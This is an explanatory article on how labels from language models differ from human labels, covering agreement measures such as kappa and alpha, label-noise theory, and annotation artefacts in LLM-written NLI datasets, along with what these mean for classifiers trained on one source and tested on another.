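# How labels made by language models differ from labels made by people, and what happens to classifiers trained on one and tested on the other

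## Labels, annotators and two ways to measure a gap between sources

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories fixed in advance, such as spam and ordinary mail, or hostile comments and harmless ones. Most classifiers learn from examples that have already been sorted. The category given to an example is its label, and the person or program that assigns it is the annotator. Developers train the classifier on one batch of labelled texts and hold back another, the test set, to count how often the classifier's answers match the labels. For decades the annotators were people, such as crowd workers paid by the item, trained coders or subject experts. More recently, a growing share of labels has come from large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which can take the same written instructions and return a category for each text. People and language models make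 different kinds of errors. A classifier trained on labels from one source can therefore do worse when tested on labels from the other, and changing who labels the test set can change its score even if the classifier and the texts stay the same.

Annotators might disagree about whether a comment under a news story, such as "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote", is hostile. One might count any rudeness as hostility, another only threats, so researchers write a codebook, which defines the categories and gives rules for applying them. Codebooks range from a few lines on a crowd worker's screen to many pages (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*). A language model receives the codebook as part of its prompt. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave doctoral students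 and language models identical codebooks, which defined the topic and the categories and included classification rules and the exact wording of the labels.

Suppose five crowd workers read the comment, and three mark it hostile. A majority vote turns this into one label, "hostile". Klie and colleagues point out that this method assumes all annotators are equally reliable and make errors at random. It can also override a minority with a sound reason for its reading. Some projects instead have an expert settle each split, or weight each annotator's vote using an estimate of which labels that person tends to confuse. Others keep the split as a soft label, here 60% hostile and 40% not.

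A gold label is whatever label a study treats as correct. It can come from a three-to-two crowd vote, an expert's ruling or a language model's output. Gold labels can still be wrong. Klie and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.1% of the test items in CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for finding names in text, have wrong labels.

### Labelling a text and writing one to order

"Generating labelled data" can mean deciding whether an existing comment is hostile, or writing a comment to fit the label "hostile". Among 298 papers in which people had labelled or written the data for a new text dataset, Klie and colleagues counted 161 with labelling only, 81 with writing only and 56 with both. Language models also do both jobs, according to *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025).

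If a person and a model label the same thousand comments, the two datasets differ only in their labels. If each writes a thousand comments instead, the texts also differ in length, vocabulary and subject. A classifier may then do well on one set and badly on the other because of style, even if every label in both sets is right.

People who write examples to fit a given label also tend to leave clues to that label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied datasets for which crowd workers had read a sentence and then written three more: one that must be true given the first, one that might be true and one that must be false. Workers often used words like "not" and "nobody" in the false sentence, so a classifier could guess the label from those words without seeing the first sentence. An annotation artefact, in the broad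 sense, is any pattern that comes from how people or models annotated a dataset and that lets a classifier predict the labels without doing the task. For example, someone who has to invent fifty hostile comments may well put "idiot" in forty of them, though all fifty are still hostile. As Gururangan and colleagues stress, artefacts do not make any single example incorrect, so checking labels one at a time will not find them.

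### Errors with and without a pattern

A tired annotator who hits the wrong key makes a random error, one unrelated to the content of the comment. An annotator who marks every comment containing a swear word as hostile, including "damn good point, thank you", makes a systematic error. A classifier can learn this error because it follows a feature of the text. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, makes the same distinction between systematic and random variation.

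People and models both make random and systematic errors. A majority vote among five people removes many random errors, because the five rarely slip on the same comment, but it doesn't remove a systematic error that most of them share. Asking one language model the same question five times doesn't help either if the model makes the same mistake each time.

### Scores and agreement

Suppose a person and a language model each label the same 100 comments, and hostile comments are rare.

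| | Model: hostile | Model: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: hostile | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Person: not hostile | 4 | 92 | 96 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

If we treat the person's labels as gold for the moment, the model's accuracy, the share of its labels that match, is 94%. Its precision on hostile comments, the share of comments it marked hostile that have that gold label, is 2 of 6, or 33%. Its recall, the share of gold hostile comments that it marked hostile, is 2 of 4, or 50%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.40 for the hostile class and 0.97 for the other. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.68, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. A program that always answered "not hostile" would reach 96% accuracy, better than the model, but a macro-F1 of only 0.49.

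The figures above treat the person's labels as correct. If the model's labels are used as gold instead, the person's precision is 50% and recall is 33%. Precision and recall swap whenever the two annotators switch roles, as Klie and colleagues note. Researchers who don't want to assume that either annotator is right use an agreement coefficient, which treats both alike and subtracts the matches expected by chance.

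Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance: κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The person labels 4% of the comments "hostile" and the model labels 6%. If each assigned labels at random at those rates, they would be expected to agree on 0.04 × 0.06 + 0.96 × 0.94 = 0.905 of the comments. Their observed agreement is 0.94, so κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

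Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement: α = 1 − Do/De, observed disagreement over the disagreement expected by chance. For two annotators and two categories, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces it to

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

where n is the number of labels (200 here, two per comment), d the number of comments on which the annotators differ (6), and n₀ and n₁ the totals of "not hostile" and "hostile" labels from both annotators together (190 and 10). The result is 1 − 199 × 6 / 1,900, again 0.37. Both coefficients equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level, and both can go below zero. They differ in their idea of chance. Kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies, while alpha pools them, and alpha also handles more than two annotators, missing labels and graded scales.

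Alpha is only 0.37 despite 94% agreement because "hostile" is rare, so nearly all the matches are on the common label, where annotators would often agree by chance. If half of all the labels were "hostile" and there were still six disagreements, alpha would be 0.88. Artstein and Poesio show in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that when a class is rare, the coefficient is close to the share of comments one annotator put in that class that the other put there too. In the table, that share is 2 out of an average of 5, or 0.4. The same pattern appears in real data. In four of the fourteen political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and people agreed on more than 85% of texts with an alpha below 0.45.

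Some statisticians regard this as a defect, the "kappa paradox". *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports an argument by the statistician Kilem Gwet that observed label frequencies are the wrong basis for estimating chance agreement. Artstein and Poesio defend the low value because annotators who cannot tell the categories apart can still agree on the common one, so the real test is whether they agree on the rare one. Their defence seems right for hostile comments, where the purpose of labelling is to find the rare class. But in a small sample, a single label can change the result considerably. If the person changed one label in the table to match the model's on a comment that only the model had marked hostile, alpha would rise from 0.37 to 0.52.

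Many researchers consider labels reliable if alpha is at least 0.8, and draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8. Klie and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. Artstein and Poesio warn that even perfect agreement shows only that two annotators apply a rule in the same way, since they may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

### The grid and the two gaps

Labels from people and labels from a language model can each be used to train a classifier or to test one, which gives four possible experiments on the same texts. Each cell below stands for a classifier's score in one of these experiments.

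| | Tested on human labels | Tested on model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | HH | HM |
| Trained on model labels | MH | MM |

The training-label gap is the change in score when the training labels switch from human to model and the test set stays fixed. It is MH − HH on human test labels and MM − HM on model test labels. The test-label gap is the change in score when the test labels switch from human to model and the classifier stays fixed. It is HM − HH for a classifier trained on human labels and MM − MH for one trained on model labels.

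A training-label gap compares two classifiers, which may treat the same comment differently in use. A test-label gap comes from scoring one classifier's unchanged answers against different answer keys.

Say that 10 of 100 test comments are friendly but contain a swear word. People label them "not hostile", the language model labels them "hostile", and the two sources agree on the other 90. Say also that each classifier learns its source's habit perfectly. Then HH and MM are both 100%, while HM and MH are both 90%. Measured on human labels, the switch to model training labels costs 10 points. Measured on the classifier trained that way, the switch to model test labels gains 10 points. The same ten comments produce both gaps, with opposite signs. A team that changed its training and test labels together would go from HH to MM and see no change at all, because

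MM − HH = (MH − HH) + (MM − MH)

and here the two terms cancel.

Now suppose the model's ten departures from the human labels are random. Given enough training examples, a classifier can still learn the human rule, so HH and MH are both 100%. But no classifier can predict random departures in the test labels, so HM and MM are both 90%. The training-label gap is zero and the test-label gap is −10 points. Raw agreement between the sources is 90% in both cases, so it can't predict either gap on its own. In a simulation, Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* found that random errors in the test labels made a classifier look worse than it was, while overuse of one label in them could make it look better.

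Most studies cover only part of the grid. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) measures a training-label gap by comparing classifiers trained on model labels with classifiers trained on gold labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measures a test-label gap. Labels from the language model Llama had a higher average F1 when scored against GPT-4's labels than against the crowd's. Some comparisons change more than the label source. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a benchmark on accounting rules, neither kind of training label was consistently better, but the set with model labels had three times as many training pairs, so the effect of source is hard to separate from the effect of quantity.

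### What a disagreement leaves open

If the person labels the comment about voting "hostile" and the language model labels it "not hostile", either label may be wrong. The model may have failed to detect the insult in "people like you", or the person may have rushed or forgotten a rule.

The item may also be ambiguous. The comment could be a joke between two old friends, and the text doesn't show whether it is. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes instructions too vague to determine a label from texts that contain too little information. A better codebook can fix only the first problem. In either case, two careful annotators can disagree without either making a mistake. Nakamura and colleagues argue that we cannot distinguish model error, human error and ambiguity by comparing a model's labels with human reference labels.

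The remaining explanation is that the person and the model apply different concepts under one name. The person may label a comment hostile if it would hurt the reader, while the model labels it hostile if it contains abuse or a threat. Each can apply its standard consistently. Political methodologists separate the loose "background concept" behind a word from the "systematized concept" that a study adopts, and a codebook that says only "mark hostile comments" leaves each annotator to choose a systematized concept. People also differ from one another in this way. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), on abusive comments online, lists differences between raters as a source of disagreement separate from unclear texts, unclear task descriptions and chance.

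Further checks can narrow down the explanation. If the person changes the label on a second reading, haste becomes more likely. If other careful readers also disagree about the comment, ambiguity becomes more likely. If the disagreement persists after the researcher clarifies the codebook, and is concentrated in one kind of comment, it suggests a systematic error or a difference in concept. Agreement coefficients cannot distinguish between those two, because the answer depends on what the researcher wants "hostile" to mean.

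## What theory predicts when labels err in a pattern

Two language models can each disagree with people on one comment in ten, yet classifiers trained on their labels can differ by ten points in accuracy because the models mislabel different comments. Machine learning researchers call any departure from the correct label "label noise", even if it follows a strict pattern. Their theory requires treating one set of labels as correct. The examples below use the human labels for this, but the mathematics would be the same if they used the model labels.

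### Three kinds of label noise

Suppose annotators sort comments into four categories: hostile, friendly, neutral and spam. Under uniform noise, every comment has the same chance of a wrong label, and all the wrong categories are equally likely. If the error rate is 12%, a hostile comment gets the label "hostile" 88% of the time and each of the other three labels 4% of the time.

Under class-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends only on the comment's correct category. An annotator might label 20% of neutral comments "friendly" but never label one "spam". Researchers record these rates in a transition matrix, which has a row for each correct category and a column for each assigned one.

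Under input-dependent noise, the chance of an error also depends on the text. An annotator might miss most sarcastic insults and almost no open threats, although both are hostile. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) write x for the input, y for the correct label and ỹ for the assigned one. The chance of each assigned label is then P(ỹ | y) for the first two kinds of noise and P(ỹ | x, y) for input-dependent noise.

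Uniform noise is random, while input-dependent noise includes systematic errors, such as marking every swear word as hostile. Language models may consistently misclassify certain topics or do worse on some linguistic styles, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026). Methods that correct for noise often assume a simpler pattern of errors. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) reports that earlier methods for classifying linked documents treated a language model's errors as uniform or, at best, class-dependent. That paper's method estimates a separate transition matrix for each cluster of similar inputs.

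### When the wrong label wins

A classifier trained on many labels estimates how often each label occurs among similar texts and predicts the most frequent one. Suppose 1,000 nearly identical insults are labelled using ten categories, with uniform noise at a rate of 60%. Then 400 of the insults carry the right label, while the 600 errors are spread over nine wrong categories, about 67 in each, so the classifier still predicts the right label.

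Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, derive the general rule. With c categories and error rate ε, uniform noise turns a category's true probability m into

m × (1 − cε/(c − 1)) + ε/(c − 1)

The formula is the same for every category, so the most probable category stays the most probable as long as the bracket is positive. The bracket is positive when ε is below (c − 1)/c, which is 50% for two categories and 90% for ten, and accuracy falls sharply once ε exceeds that threshold.

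Class-dependent noise can change a classifier's predictions at a lower error rate than uniform noise can. If all the errors on neutral comments go to "friendly", the wrong label becomes more common than the right one once the error rate passes 50%, however many categories there are. For ambiguous comments, errors that run in one direction can change the most common label at an even lower rate. Suppose a language model misses 30% of hostile comments and never marks a harmless one as hostile. If people would call a comment hostile 60% of the time, the model would do so only 0.7 × 60% = 42% of the time, so a classifier trained on the model's labels would label it harmless.

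Input-dependent noise doesn't always harm a classifier. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied two-category problems in which the chance of an error varies from text to text but is the same for both labels. They proved that if this chance is below one half for every text, the most accurate classifier on the noisy labels is also the most accurate on the correct ones. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves more generally that this holds for any number of categories when the noise leaves the most likely label for every input unchanged. A language model that always mislabels one kind of comment breaks this condition. Even if its overall error rate is only 2%, all its labels for those comments are wrong, so a classifier trained on them can only learn the wrong answer.

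Oyen and colleagues tested how much the location of label errors affects accuracy. They generated points in two dimensions from up to ten overlapping categories, changed some labels and trained a small neural network. Uniform noise did little harm until it reached its tipping point. The most damaging noise gave the most likely wrong label to points far from any boundary between categories, where the right label was clearest. It lowered accuracy substantially at error rates of only 10% and 20%, because it created a new boundary in a region that had none. By this reasoning, a language model that mislabels comments on one clear-cut topic does more harm than one that inconsistently labels comments people also find hard.

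These guarantees assume plentiful data and a classifier flexible enough to learn the best rule. Menon and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that some common training methods for simple linear classifiers can end up close to random guessing even under uniform noise. The guarantee for input-dependent noise covers accuracy but not F1. Marking a comment hostile when its probability of being hostile exceeds 50% gives the best accuracy, and noise that affects both labels equally doesn't change that threshold. But the best F1 for a rare class usually needs a lower threshold. If that threshold is 30% on correct labels and the noise rate for a comment is 20%, the equivalent threshold on noisy labels is 38%. A developer with only noisy labels can't calculate this because they don't know the noise rate for each kind of comment.

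### Changing the texts and changing the labels

A dataset depends on which texts occur, written P(X), and how the annotator labels each text, written P(Y | X). Labelling existing comments changes only P(Y | X), while writing new comments on request changes both. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Yucheng Lu and Kazimier Smith argue that labelling existing text is therefore safer in theory when plenty of unlabelled text is available.

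The two changes have different remedies. If a training set has hardly any comments about sport but its labels follow the same rule as the test labels, a classifier may do badly on sport for lack of examples, and adding correctly labelled sports comments will help. If the training set has plenty of sports comments but labels them by a different rule, adding more comments labelled the same way will only reinforce that rule.

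Studies that change both the inputs and the labels are hard to interpret. Oyen and colleagues criticize two experiments on these grounds because replacing artificial label errors with real ones from the web also changed the inputs.

### Splitting the error in two

Lu and Smith use a formula to explain why adding more model labels eventually stops helping. P stands for the target labelling, which gives the probability of each label for a text. P_S is the language model's labelling, and P̂ is the labelling that the trained classifier has learned. They measure the distance between two labellings by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

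KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

where the sum runs over the possible labels. It is zero when P and Q are identical, and large when Q gives little probability to labels that are common under P. Averaged over the training sets that the classifier might have received, the error is roughly

E[KL(P ‖ P̂)] ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

The first term is the distance from the target labelling to the language model's, and it does not depend on the classifier or the size of the training set. The second is the average distance from the language model's labelling to the classifier's. Training on more of the language model's labels shrinks the second term but not the first, so performance reaches a plateau.

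For example, people might mark 90% of a group of comments hostile while the language model marks 70%. If the classifier cannot tell the comments apart, the first term is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12 with natural logarithms. This value stays the same whether the developer buys a thousand model labels or a million, but a better prompt, another language model or some human labels could reduce it.

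A positive first term doesn't always mean lower accuracy, because the formula measures errors in probabilities. In this group "hostile" is the most common label under both labellings, so a classifier trained on either would give the same answer, though with different confidence. If the language model marked only 40% of the comments hostile, the first term would rise to 0.55 and a classifier trained on its labels would give a different answer. Heskes (2025) proved in *Bias-variance decompositions* that accuracy cannot be split as cleanly.

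The percentages describe a group of comments, which also matters because the divergence for a single text can be infinite. A language model set to give a text the same label every time assigns zero probability to every other label, so the divergence is infinite if even a few people would choose one of them.

Lu and Smith take their formula from Heskes (1998), in *Bias/Variance Decompositions for Likelihood-Based Estimators*, but the original has something else in the middle:

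E[KL(P ‖ P̂)] = KL(P ‖ P̄) + E[KL(P̄ ‖ P̂)]

Here P̄ is the geometric mean of the labellings learned by classifiers trained on different training sets. To calculate it, we average the logarithms of the classifiers' probabilities for each label, undo the logarithm, and rescale the results to add up to 1. If half the classifiers put a comment's chance of being hostile at 60% and half at 80%, P̄ is about 71%. The equation is exact, and *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) gives a short proof for a wider family of error measures. Heskes (2025) showed that the equation does not hold in general if P̄ is replaced by any other middle point.

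Putting P_S in the middle instead leaves out a term. Subtracting one formula from the other gives it as

Σ (P(y) − P_S(y)) × log(P_S(y) / P̄(y))

This is zero if the trained classifiers centre on the language model's labelling, so that P̄ equals P_S. The substitution is therefore reasonable when the classifier can represent the patterns in the language model's labels and has enough labels to learn them. It is doubtful when training data are scarce, the classifier is too simple or training stops early, because the classifiers may then centre elsewhere, possibly closer to the human labelling. Suppose that in the group above they centre on 80% hostile, between the language model's 70% and the people's 90%. The exact first term is then 0.04 instead of 0.12. The plateau is still a sound prediction for a flexible classifier with many labels, but its height is less certain for a small classifier.

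Lu and Smith call their terms "approximation error" and "estimation error", which can mislead. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, point out that approximation error normally means the loss from restricting the choice to one family of classifiers, whereas Lu and Smith's first term would remain even without that restriction. Lu and Smith also use the formula to explain why classifiers trained on model labels gave less stable predictions in their experiments. But the target P doesn't appear in the second term, so a language model's distance from P cannot by itself increase that term. Lu and Smith acknowledge that they don't treat this part of their argument rigorously.

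### One thousand comments

In an invented extension of the earlier swear-word example, a language model and a group of people label the same 1,000 comments and differ on 100. The human labels follow a rule that a classifier can learn. An ideal classifier is trained on as many model-labeled examples as it needs, then tested on new comments of the same kind. If the disagreements are scattered, it again scores 100% on human labels and 90% on model labels.

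Now suppose that all 100 disagreements are about boxing. People mark comments like "he'll knock him out cold" as harmless, and the language model marks them as hostile. The classifier learns to mark them as hostile too, and the two scores swap. The last two rows of the table add cases in which the language model mislabels only some of the boxing comments, with no pattern to which ones.

| Where the model's 100 departures fall | Classifier's score on human labels | Classifier's score on model labels |
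|---|---|---|
| Scattered over all 1,000 comments | 100% | 90% |
| On all of 100 boxing comments | 90% | 100% |
| On 100 of 150 boxing comments | 85% | 95% |
| On 100 of 250 boxing comments | 100% | 90% |

The language model's labels match people's on 90% of comments in every row. A classifier trained on those labels can do better because it learns the most common label for each kind of comment and discards the exceptions. In the first and last rows the exceptions are the language model's errors, so the classifier scores ten points higher than the language model. In the third row most boxing comments carry the wrong label, so the classifier discards the 50 correct labels as exceptions. It gets all 150 boxing comments wrong and scores five points lower than the language model. Both outcomes occur with real labels. In Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers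 on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, some classifiers scored higher than the language model that had labelled their training data and others scored lower.

A developer who has only model labels would see 90% in the first row and 100% in the second, and would prefer the worse classifier. Checking a small sample against human labels would reveal the difference if the sample included enough boxing comments. Random errors in the human labels, though, would lower every score in the middle column.

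### How real labels err

People and language models both make errors that are more patterned than scattered. The clearest early evidence about people came from Chong, Hong and Manning's *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022). They used 1,827 tweets in which experts, and later crowd workers, had labelled each word's part of speech. They replaced up to 20% of the labels with errors, some artificial and some taken from crowd workers who disagreed with the experts, and trained a classifier on each version.

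Under uniform and class-dependent noise, accuracy on the experts' labels stayed high. With the harder kinds of human error, it fell steadily as errors increased, while accuracy on test labels containing the same kind of error appeared to rise. The second row of the boxing example shows the same effect, except that here the pattern comes from people. The human errors were also harder to detect, because a trained classifier gave many of them as high a probability as correct labels, while it gave artificial errors a low one.

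In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) compared labels from people and a language model on the same 5,885 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a dataset for finding names in text. They used a carefully corrected version of the labels, containing 9,685 names, as the gold labels and collected six other sets. The table compares three of those six: the original experts' labels, a majority vote of crowd workers, and the output of GPT-3.5, a language model several generations old.

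| | Experts | Crowd vote | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names marked | 9,644 | 7,188 | 11,349 |
| Share of errors: missed a name | 10% | 62% | 23% |
| Share of errors: marked something that isn't a name | 3% | 10% | 45% |
| Share of errors: wrong type of name | 74% | 16% | 28% |
| F1 against gold labels | 94.5 | 63.4 | 54.4 |

The crowd's errors were mostly missed names, GPT-3.5's were mostly false names, and the experts' were mostly confusions between types, such as a place and an organisation. A classifier trained on the crowd's labels would tend to mark too few names, and one trained on GPT-3.5's labels would tend to mark too many. Newer models may make far fewer errors on this task, so the error totals are less informative today than the differences in the kinds of error.

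Merdjanovska and colleagues then tested whether a transition matrix captures everything that matters. For each set of labels, they made an artificial copy with the same rates of confusion between categories, but with the errors placed at random among the words of each category. Classifiers trained on the real errors usually did worse on gold test labels than those trained on the copy, by 6.0 F1 points for GPT-3.5's labels, 3.9 for the experts' and 1.8 for the crowd's. Real noise isn't always worse, though. With labels from automatic rules, another of the six sets, classifiers trained on the real errors did 2.8 points better. The copies matched the real error rates for single words but not for whole names. Still, the copy of GPT-3.5's labels had slightly more wrong names than the original, which makes the six-point loss harder to attribute to the number of errors.

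The classifiers also learned artificial and real label errors at different speeds. With artificial noise, a classifier learned the general rule before it memorised the wrong labels, so for a while it fitted the gold labels better than the noisy ones. This never happened with real noise. Even stopping training at the ideal moment raised the score of the classifier trained on GPT-3.5's labels only from 62.6 to 63.6, while training only on sentences with no label errors raised it to 75.7.

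Ye and colleagues plotted transition matrices for labels from a newer language model, Llama-3-70b, on a task with nine categories, in which the annotator names the relation between two words in a sentence, such as cause and effect. About half the labels were wrong. Accuracy varied widely between categories, and the errors clustered on related categories, in a pattern similar to that of other language models. Under artificial uniform noise, accuracy was about the same in every category and the errors were spread evenly.

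Ye and colleagues found Llama's errors more like "real-world" noise than artificial noise. This is weak evidence about human annotators, because the real-world labels came from a majority vote of 164 labelling rules written by experts. A transition matrix also averages over all the texts in a category, so it cannot show whether errors depend on the text. Their training results are closer to a test of the theory. With half the labels wrong, an ordinary classifier reached 65% accuracy under uniform noise, where the tipping point for nine categories is 89% wrong labels. It reached only 41% accuracy when all the mislabelled texts in each category were given the label of one similar category, where the tipping point is 50% wrong labels. Trained on Llama's labels, it reached 52% accuracy.

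Neither experiment shows how many of a language model's errors fall on texts that are hard for everyone. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that disagreements between models and people cluster in texts that people also disagree about. Such errors fall near the boundaries between categories, where Oyen and colleagues' theory predicts less harm. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to estimate this share by giving the task to a new pair of human annotators. If the new annotators and the language model each make a given type of error on 10% of texts, their formula attributes half of the model's errors to the difficulty of the task. But the formula uses only the two rates, so it would give the same answer if people and the model had failed on entirely different texts. The paper also calls errors due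 to ambiguity "systematic" and a model's own errors "random", although a model's own errors can be the most regular of all, as when it marks every boxing comment as hostile.

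## Tests on text written to fit a label

The theory above assumes that people and language models label the same texts. When they instead write texts to fit given labels, artefacts in the texts can reveal the labels. Most of the evidence on how people and language models differ here comes from one task, natural language inference.

### Guessing the label without the premise

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis certainly true (entailment), certainly false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). If the premise is "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", then "There are two women outdoors" is an entailment and "There are two women in the living room" is a contradiction.

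Both hypotheses come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues built in 2015. It is one of the datasets for which crowd workers wrote one sentence to fit each label. The workers saw the captions of Flickr photographs, but not the photographs themselves.

To look for artefacts in such a dataset, researchers train a classifier on the hypotheses and labels without the premises. Nobody can tell whether "There are two women outdoors" follows from a sentence they haven't seen, so if the dataset has no artefacts, this hypothesis-only classifier should be right about a third of the time. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues reached 67% on SNLI this way, and about 53% on MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources.

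They traced the clues to shortcuts that workers took. To write an entailment, some workers deleted words from the caption. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Neutral hypotheses were longer, often because the worker had added a purpose. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", they gave the sample answers "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" indicated entailment, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" indicated a neutral label.

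Gururangan and colleagues also tested three NLI models that read both sentences. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and 72.7% on the "hard" remainder. They concluded that earlier scores had overstated progress on the task. Deleting the easy pairs doesn't solve the problem, because it can create new clues. If a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word is left in entailments and neutral pairs, and so helps a classifier rule out contradiction.

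### The same instructions for three language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions, including the example about dogs, to GPT-4, Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version) and the much smaller Mistral 7B. They changed the wording slightly so that a program could read the output. Each model wrote three hypotheses per caption for a third of SNLI's training captions (133,629 pairs) and all of its evaluation captions (6,525 pairs). The models did not copy SNLI word for word. When a model and a crowd worker wrote for the same caption and label, shared words made up only about a fifth of all the words they used between them.

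The researchers then read 300 pairs from each source and recorded how often they agreed with the intended label. They also trained two hypothesis-only classifiers, BERT and Naive Bayes, on each source. BERT is a small language model that developers often adapt for classification, while Naive Bayes only counts how often each word occurs with each label.

| Who wrote the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with | Same, entailments only | BERT, hypothesis only | Naive Bayes, hypothesis only |
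|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7% | 87% | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 84% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 73% | 91% | 85% |
| Mistral | 83.7% | 70% | 86% | 80% |

The researchers dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. GPT-4's lead over the crowd was only five pairs out of 300, too few to show that its labels were better. GPT-4's labels were about as good as the crowd's, but BERT could still predict 96% of them without the premise.

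Label quality may be worse on material that is harder than photo captions. In *Math Natural Language Inference (2025)*, GPT-4 wrote hypotheses for mathematical sentences and later labelled its own pairs. It labelled as entailment 41.4% of the pairs it had written to be neutral, so each of those pairs was either written or labelled wrongly.

### The give-away words

Proebsting and Poliak counted a word as a give-away if at least 80% of the hypotheses containing it had the same label. These are the ten most frequent give-away words for each source and label. The count was case-sensitive, so "No" and "no" are separate words.

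| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Humans, least, activity, multiple, interacting, motion, physical, occupied, balances, consuming | tall, sad, first, owner, birthday, winning, favorite, professional, vacation, win | sleeping, Nobody, asleep, couch, naked, tv, cats, TV, No, television |
| GPT-4 | person, outdoors, individual, individuals, There, Individuals, interacting, activity, gathered, public | to, for, his, friends, enjoying, couple, from, taking, practicing, team | swimming, pool, reading, book, sleeping, cooking, cat, dress, alone, library |
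| Llama 2 | person, People, standing, outdoors, engaging, Three, gathered, activity, public, vehicle | Someone, trying, going, break, fun, practicing, ride, or, discussing, catch | celebrity, actually, cat, Everyone, adult, fashion, red, signing, autographs, sleeping |
| Mistral | There, outdoors, three, four, urban, consuming, multiple, vertical, acrobatic, many | be, trying, may, having, going, or, friends, It, could, fun | The, sitting, bench, not, subject, couch, empty, cards, no, movie |

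No word is on all four lists. SNLI shares "activity" and "sleeping" with GPT-4 and Llama, "interacting" with GPT-4, and "multiple", "consuming" and "couch" with Mistral. None of SNLI's ten neutral words is on any model's list. "Outdoors" is the only word that all three models share. It is not on SNLI's list, although Gururangan and colleagues had found it among SNLI's strongest signs of entailment.

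People and models wrote hypotheses in similar ways, but their wording was less similar. Both wrote entailments by using more general terms and neutral hypotheses by inventing a detail, though crowd workers tended to add an adjective ("tall", "sad") and models an intention or a relationship ("trying", "friends"). For contradictions, both often described the people in the photo doing something incompatible with it. Crowd workers described them sleeping, GPT-4 swimming, and Mistral sitting on a bench.

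The models repeated themselves far more than the people who wrote SNLI. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in over 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 training contradictions. SNLI's most frequent give-away for contradiction, "sleeping", occurs only 1,747 times. A Naive Bayes classifier using only ten words passed 60% accuracy on every model's text, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

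Part of this difference comes from the procedure. Many people wrote SNLI, and their instructions asked them not to reuse the same sentence. Each generated dataset came from a single model, which received one caption at a time and had no record of having already used the swimming pool thousands of times. Some give-aways also come directly from the dogs example, such as "catch" for Llama and "sitting" and "couch" for Mistral. Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt, and varying the examples or asking for several different contradictions at once might produce a less repetitive dataset.

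### Reading the cross-source table both ways

An earlier version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak (2024), *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gives the accuracy of every BERT classifier on every source's test set. The input to these classifiers did not include the premise.

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on GPT-4 | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral |
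|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 88% | 70% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 96% | 73% | 68% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 81% | 91% | 70% |
| Mistral | 51% | 72% | 77% | 86% |

Each column compares four classifiers on one test set, and the classifier trained on text from the same source as the test set always scores highest. Replacing the crowd's training text with GPT-4's lowers the score on SNLI by seven points but raises it on GPT-4's text by eight, so which training text appears better depends on the test set.

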